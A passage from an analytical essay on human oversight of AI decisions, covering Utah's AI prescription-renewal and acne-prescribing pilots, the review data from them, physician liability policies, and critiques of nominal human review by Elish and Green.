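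| Competence | Necessary competence and training | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | Ability to judge the work against the criteria |
| Time | "Necessary support", with no minimum | A deadline for the decision, with no minimum for the review | No minimum |
| Authority to override | Yes | Yes, since the professional makes the decision | Yes, since AI cannot set the mark alone |
| Proof that review works | No duty to measure how many errors reviewers catch | Periodic review of the software, not of the reviewers | None in the rule |

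### Utah's experiment with less review

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company followed a contract that included safety and privacy protections. The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

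A patient proves their identity online and names the drug. The system checks the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects and changes in health. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that each renewal costs $4 and that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician.

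The most important safeguard in Utah's AI prescription program is that a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but this applies only in the first phase. In the second phase, doctors would review the decisions afterwards, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review reported an early plan to end advance review for each class of drugs after 250 prescriptions. But doctors were still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

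Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, the AI requested more information, such as a laboratory test. Origo reports that the doctors considered this caution justified in 69% of these cases and excessive in 31%.

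At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests, and the doctors would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. They would also think that the AI had held back about 87 patients unnecessarily. Without advance review, the 65 disputed renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, suggests that few of them would be dangerous. Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

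The 91% agreement may overstate how often the AI was right. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they were checking recommendations instead of deciding independently, so automation bias may have raised the figure. The published results also don't compare these patients with others whose usual clinics renewed their drugs. A busy clinic may approve a renewal with a couple of clicks, so the AI might be safer than ordinary practice even if some of its recommendations are wrong. The state has started an independent review.

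Doctors object both to the risks and to how Utah introduced the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board. Smith says that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months. The system asks about such changes, but a patient may not know that dark stools can signal bleeding. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, says the system has been too cautious. Smith and Boyd could both be right, since the doctors disagreed with some of the system's renewals and some of its referrals.

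The licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven members then signed a letter asking the state to halt it. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every decision and the pilot was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care", KUER reports. The doctor's review was a good reason to continue the first phase, but not for moving to the second. The board that oversees the programme has five AI specialists and no doctors, according to Perrone, although the state says several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before its launch. Regulators have since removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

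Supporters expect cheaper and easier care, and Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the pilot in this way. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told Perrone that the opposition comes mainly from economic fears. Doctors do have an income to protect, but that doesn't answer Smith's point about ulcers.

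Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's main evidence came from 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, which requires noticing when a drug the patient already takes has become unsafe.

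Utah went further in October by allowing an app from the company Nolla Health to choose and prescribe a patient's first acne treatment from eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the app sends them, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. Later, a doctor will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

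If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, a doctor would check 100. If 5% were faulty and the doctor recognised every fault, the check would almost certainly find at least one. If 1% were faulty, there would be a 37% chance of finding none. Even a fault the doctor found might be a month old. This schedule seems acceptable for a cream that may cause redness or peeling, but it would be much harder to defend for blood thinners.

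Two more companies have permission to test AI in Utah, one for renewals and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that clinicians will initially review the output of both. Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. Such permissions will eventually improve care if the critics who argued against review in JAMA are right about how AI will develop. The pilots will show this only if they compare patients' health with and without review.

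### Who answers for a missed error?

No person writes Nolla's prescriptions, but each one carries a clinician's name. Ashoo quotes a policy adopted in 2024 by the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose member boards license and discipline American doctors. It states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. Under the policy, doctors who cannot explain how a complex system reached its recommendation must still interpret the output and justify their own decisions.

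In its 2026 framework, produced with the Digital Medicine Society, the American Medical Association also keeps doctors responsible but claims more authority for them. Axios reports that the framework lists stewardship of technology, clinical judgement and human connection among a physician's lasting responsibilities. A steward would have some say in which system the hospital buys and how staff use it. A doctor who only signs the system's output may have the responsibility that the federation describes without any of that power.

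Neither policy settles who pays when an AI error harms a patient. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided. A patient might therefore recover nothing from a doctor who missed the AI's mistake if most doctors would have missed it too. Axios reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed.

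In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where people blamed the operators although a light on the control panel had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received a signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

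The doctor who signs a report every 72 seconds is in a similar position. The hospital set the pace and the vendor set the threshold, but the doctor's name is on the report. Defenders of professional responsibility can reply that doctors are paid for their judgement and may refuse to sign what they haven't read. Doctors would also have less reason to look for errors if they never had to answer for missing them. This reply is convincing when a doctor has time to read each report and can refuse to sign without risking their job. Otherwise, it would be fairer to divide the blame according to who controlled the workload, the settings and the choice of system.

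A nominal reviewer may also protect a hospital less than Elish's argument implies. If people learned that the doctor had 72 seconds for each report, many might blame the hospital for setting that pace.

In a 2022 article, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The rules can then do harm by making a flawed tool look acceptable, because an agency can answer complaints about the tool's accuracy by pointing to the person overseeing it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

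Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. Under a rule like this, Utah could not have allowed the pilot without figures on how many unsafe renewals doctors catch, and a hospital would have had to test its 72-second reviews.

One reply is that imperfect review can still prevent harm, as when clinicians in Kenya kept many of the AI's harmful recommendations out of their notes. The AI Act also doesn't rely on oversight alone. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management. Ofqual's rule restricts what exam boards may do with AI, so it is hard to accuse Ofqual of using human review to make machine marking acceptable.

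These replies show that a weak review can be better than none, but Green is still right to demand evidence. The Kenyan clinicians left even more harmful recommendations in, and we know this only because researchers counted them. A regulator could require a similar count from any hospital that cites human review as a safeguard. Counting would cost little compared with the review itself, although small clinics would need to pool their cases.

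### Whose control do the rules protect?

Most of these rules protect an individual's formal right to decide a case but leave managers in control of the conditions in which that person decides. Under the AI Act, a radiologist must be able to override the software, but the hospital chooses the radiologist, the training and the number of scans. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before subjecting workers to a high-risk system, but it doesn't require their agreement. Teachers who want a vote on the software or guaranteed time to check marks would have to get them another way, such as through a union contract.

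California's law protects individual discretion better than the others because the responsible professional must consider the patient's circumstances and take calls from the treating doctor. It also gives colleagues a small role, since insurers must involve practising clinicians in writing the criteria for judging medical necessity and must evaluate those criteria every year. But insurers can choose which clinicians to involve, and the law gives those clinicians no power to suspend the software.

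Utah at first bypassed the profession's own regulator, the licensing board. Boyd told the board that individual physicians could not opt out of the Doctronic programme because the choice belonged to patients. Nolla met the board before getting approval, and the board chose a physician who will oversee the reviews of Nolla's acne prescriptions. The profession regained some authority over how doctors check the AI, but the state still decided whether to approve the pilot.
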